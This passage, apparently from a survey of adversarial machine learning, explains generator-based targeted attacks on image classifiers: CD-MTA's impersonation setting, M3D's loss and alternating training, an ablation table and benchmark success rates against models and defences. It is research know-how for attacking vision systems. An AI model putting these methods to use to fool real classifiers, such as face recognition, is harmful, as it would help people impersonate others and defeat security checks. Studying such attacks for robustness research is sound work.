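CD-MTA's tests on other datasets avoid this leak. The attacker still needs a picture of the target category, and the tests took these pictures from the victim dataset's evaluation images. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because someone who wants to impersonate a person will usually have a photograph of them.

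The ImageNet test of CD-MTA is less strict because the surrogate that guided the generator's training had already been trained on all 1,000 classes. The generator was trained on 200 classes and targeted the other 800, reaching 34.64% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

### When the surrogate has the target class

If both models have ImageNet's categories, the attacker can use cross-entropy towards the target, and one of the strongest generators does exactly that. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, trained their generator, M3D, against two ImageNet classifiers $D_1$ and $D_2$ that keep changing. For a perturbed image $x'$ and target $t$, the generator minimises

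$$J_{D_1}(x',t) + J_{D_2}(x',t) + \|D_1(x') - D_2(x')\|_1.$$

The two classifiers start with the same architecture, and training alternates between them and the generator. The classifiers are trained to make their predictions differ as much as possible on perturbed images while still classifying clean images correctly. The generator then has to find perturbations that make both classifiers predict the target class, so it should depend less on one model's decision boundary. M3D uses the target label, both class heads and the true labels of the clean images, so it relies on labels more than any of the attacks above.

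The table shows where the improvement comes from, using an ablation with ResNet-50 surrogates. The values are targeted success rates in percent on ImageNet victims at a budget of 16. The last column is for a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures. The TTP figures come from Naseer and colleagues' paper.

| Generator | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Altered-texture ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
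| TTP | 78.2 | 81.6 | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy, one fixed classifier | 71.3 | 81.7 | 24.2 |
| Cross-entropy, two changing classifiers | 76.9 | 85.1 | 31.5 |
| M3D, with the disagreement term | 92.4 | 94.4 | 65.4 |

The generator that Zhao, Chu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and one fixed classifier came close to TTP on DenseNet-121, although GAP, another generator trained with cross-entropy, had reached only 71.7%. Their generator smooths the perturbation as TTP does, which may explain some of the difference. Making the two classifiers disagree improved transfer far more than simply using two.

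In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, M3D had the highest average targeted success rate of the three generators, at 46.8% across 13 models and defences. TTP reached 29.9%, and AIM, which inserts information from an image of the target concept into the generator, reached 23.2%. M3D succeeded on 60.5% of images against the transformer Swin and 32.5% against ViT, but on only 0.2% against an adversarially trained model.

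M3D can't target the class "curlew" if its classifiers don't have that class. An attacker could still train it to target a related class chosen with a correspondence matrix. Comparing that version with CD-MTA on the same bird classifiers would show whether a strong classification loss with a related target class works better than a feature loss with a picture of a curlew.
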